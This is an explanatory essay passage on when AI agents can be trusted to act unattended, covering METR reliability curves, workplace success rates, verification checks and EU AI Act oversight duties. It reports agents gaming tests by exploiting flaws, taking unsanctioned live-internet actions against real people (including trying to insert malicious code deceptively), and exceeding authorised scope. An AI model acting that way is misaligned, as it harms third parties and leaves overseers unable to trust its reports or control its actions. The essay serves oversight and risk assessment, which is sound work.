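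Sensing is also incomplete, because the agent receives only what its tools return. The right action often depends on facts the tools may not report, such as what the user meant, whether a file is the only copy, and whether a system is real or part of a test. The agent can also have too much control, whereas the ship with the clogged strainer lacked an actuator. An agent with a person's password can do nearly everything that person can, so the designer needs to limit its authority, as Boeing limited the yaw damper to 3 degrees of rudder.

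The reliability test needs a target. In mature fields, an assessor may be able to look up a threshold in an approved standard, but Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) note in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that general-purpose AI has no such standard. They add that choosing a threshold takes both technical and moral judgement, so the safety team should not do it alone. Until a standard exists, the assessor has to derive the target from the harm a failure could cause.

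### What the success rates mean

The best-known reliability figures for agents come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. It gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

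p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time (the 50% horizon), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), which relayed a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick. Half or even four-fifths is far too low for most unattended work, so an assessor will want to know where the curve reaches 99%. Taking h as 960 minutes:

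b = ln 4 / ln(960 / 186) ≈ 0.845

t = 960 × 99^(−1/0.845) ≈ 4 minutes

This is an unvalidated extrapolation, not a METR result. If the true 50% horizon were 24 hours and the 80% figure stayed the same, the curve would be flatter and the answer would drop below two minutes. The data therefore support only an estimate of about four minutes or less.

METR publishes no 99% figure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR would need many more very short tasks to produce one, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the calculation above starts from one such measurement. The estimates also depend on the statistical method. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

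The curve is an average over tasks, and an agent's results on individual tasks are more extreme. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, one agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a company wants to automate one task, an agent may therefore be much more or less reliable at it than the curve suggests. The company has to test the agent on varied examples of that task, and 300 successes without a failure would support a claim of a 99% success rate.

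Agents can also cheat on tests. METR (2026) found in June that the time horizon it measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test instead of solving the task. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. A high score is therefore weak evidence for an assessor unless somebody has checked how the agent earned it.

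*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder set of tasks that METR released in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the slope has stayed the same, the 99% horizon would be about 10 minutes. Both assumptions are guesses, but the result suggests that the horizon for dependable work is still short, though growing fast.

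The agents did worse on tasks whose answers a computer could not check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Success rates on real work

Success on benchmark tasks may overstate success at work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites differences that METR itself lists between its original tasks and real work: software scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and few tasks penalize a single mistake. The last difference matters most to an assessor, because a function that tolerates mistakes is the easiest kind to run without a human.

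OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents used by the company's staff succeed at real research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The type of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

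In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and ways of judging success all differ. OpenAI's figures also doubled in seven months, so they don't show a fixed limit. But an assessor should still give more weight to results from real work than to a benchmark, and the most weight to results from the workplace in question.

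Other tests from November 2026 also show that agents are not yet dependable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced a benchmark on which the best model scored 12%, although they deliberately chose hard tasks.

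Scores that measure consistency are the most informative for an assessor. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a data analysis test correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. If every question were equally hard and every attempt independent, the model would score 91% on a single attempt. A company that quotes only the single-attempt figure makes the model look more dependable than it is.

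### Agents that exceeded their instructions

A success rate counts all failures equally, but an agent that gives up does less harm than one that takes an unauthorised action. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents under test had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 such runs out of 122, or about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%.

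That is not the rate in normal use, because the task was a cybersecurity challenge and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. The runs were also not fully independent, because later agents found and reused material left by an earlier one. The rate also varied by model. Nine of the 10 runs with such actions were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 combined runs.

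AISI found no resulting harm. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called the case the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to.

The failure began with the written function, which did not include instructions to stay off the live internet or leave real people alone because AISI had not thought them necessary. Some misconfigured prompts also made the task seem impossible by permitted means, but agents exceeded their limits in some correctly configured runs too. AISI cannot yet say when the agents' outputs reflected an understanding that their targets were real.

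The override worked, but security staff did not notice unusual traffic until 28 July, three days after the actions began. They then stopped every run within an hour. AISI is now adding narrower network controls and a monitor that can block actions as they happen.

OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. An assessor who wants to use the new model should ask how it performed on the tests that led OpenAI to drop the old one.

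Extra agents do not make a good backup if they run the same model, because they can share a weakness, as the two navigation units on Ariane 5 did. Agents that communicate can also spread a bad plan. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR's review found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

### Tasks that come closest to passing

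An agent can be safe to leave alone even if it often fails, as long as something catches the failures. Suppose an agent succeeds on a share s of its attempts, and an automatic check accepts every correct result but also a share m of the wrong ones. If the agent keeps trying until the check accepts something, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

(1 − s)m / (s + (1 − s)m)

With a check that lets through 1% of wrong results, the outcome still depends on the agent:

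| Success per attempt | Accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 46% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 8.3% |

When an agent rarely succeeds, the check has to be run on many attempts, and each run could produce an error. The operator should therefore limit attempts and pass the remaining cases to a person. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that the agent cannot influence the check. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows why the check has to run where the agent can't read or change it.

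Tasks are best suited to full automation when the system has limited permissions, software can check its results, and someone can reverse its actions. The table applies these criteria to typical tasks.

| Task | Permissions | Check | If the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert old files to a new format | Read the originals, write to a new folder | Compare the contents automatically | Delete the copy and try again |
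| Watch a long computation and report trouble | Read only | An ordinary alarm for the worst faults | Someone loses time |
| Sort incoming mail into folders | Move messages, never delete or send | Regular samples by a person | Move them back, if nobody missed a deadline |
| Refund customers up to a small limit | One payment type, with a daily total | Match against the order | The loss cannot exceed the total |
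| Write to strangers on a company's behalf | Send messages | Software cannot judge tone or truth reliably | Nobody can unsend them |
| Change a live database | Write and delete | Tests cover only known faults | Depends on backups the agent cannot reach |

The first task comes close to passing all three tests, and the last two fail unless a person approves the action. A runtime monitor can enforce the limits in the first four because each boundary is simple, such as a folder, a sum of money or a type of action. No comparable rule can identify misleading messages. A second language model can screen messages, but it is also a learned component and may share the first model's weaknesses.

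Delaying an action can make it reversible. If outgoing messages wait for an hour, a person has time to respond to an alarm before they go out. This helps only if something raises the alarm, and the operator has to include the delay in the time budget.

### How much to delegate

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue against developing agents that can write and run their own code without limits set in advance. They argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, because an error can pass from one step to the next and reach more of the user's data and accounts before anyone sees it. As an example of why human checks matter, they cite a 1980 incident in which US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the alarm was false by comparing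 it with other sources.

The example supports keeping a person in charge of irreversible decisions, as long as that person has independent information and enough time. Someone who sees only the agent's summary of its work has neither. Mitchell's argument also allows a good deal of delegation, since an agent confined to one folder is not fully autonomous in her sense.

Delegating more work to AI agents could bring large benefits. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These researchers build such systems, but their answers suggest that the agents are very useful. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so requiring human approval at every step would waste much of that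 speed.

Frequent approvals may add little safety. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request needs 30 seconds of thought, a person must spend an hour and 40 minutes a day on them. Few people will keep that up when nearly every request is harmless, and Bainbridge's doubts about human monitors apply here too. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that people can control AI without inspecting every action. They suggest borrowing methods from other fields of engineering, such as giving a system only the permissions it needs and adding circuit breakers that cut it off.

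The two sides disagree largely about whether limits outside the agent will hold as agents become more capable. AISI's incident supports both sides. No agent broke out of the sandbox (the isolated computer in which the agents ran), but the limits AISI had set were too wide, and luck and careful strangers prevented harm. An operator can reasonably let an agent act without approval when the worst possible result is tolerable, and require approval for all other actions.

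### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets credit. Their makers will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy.

The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system in a safe state. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For most systems that identify people remotely by face or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

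These duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month. Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, but the EU has to take its requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, which is one purpose of EASA's proposal.

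Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not rule out a high-risk system that acts without a person approving each action, but someone must be able to monitor it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign competent people to oversee it. A company that wants only a person on call will have to show that this is enough oversight for the risk, and that the system can detect its own problems in time to call that person.
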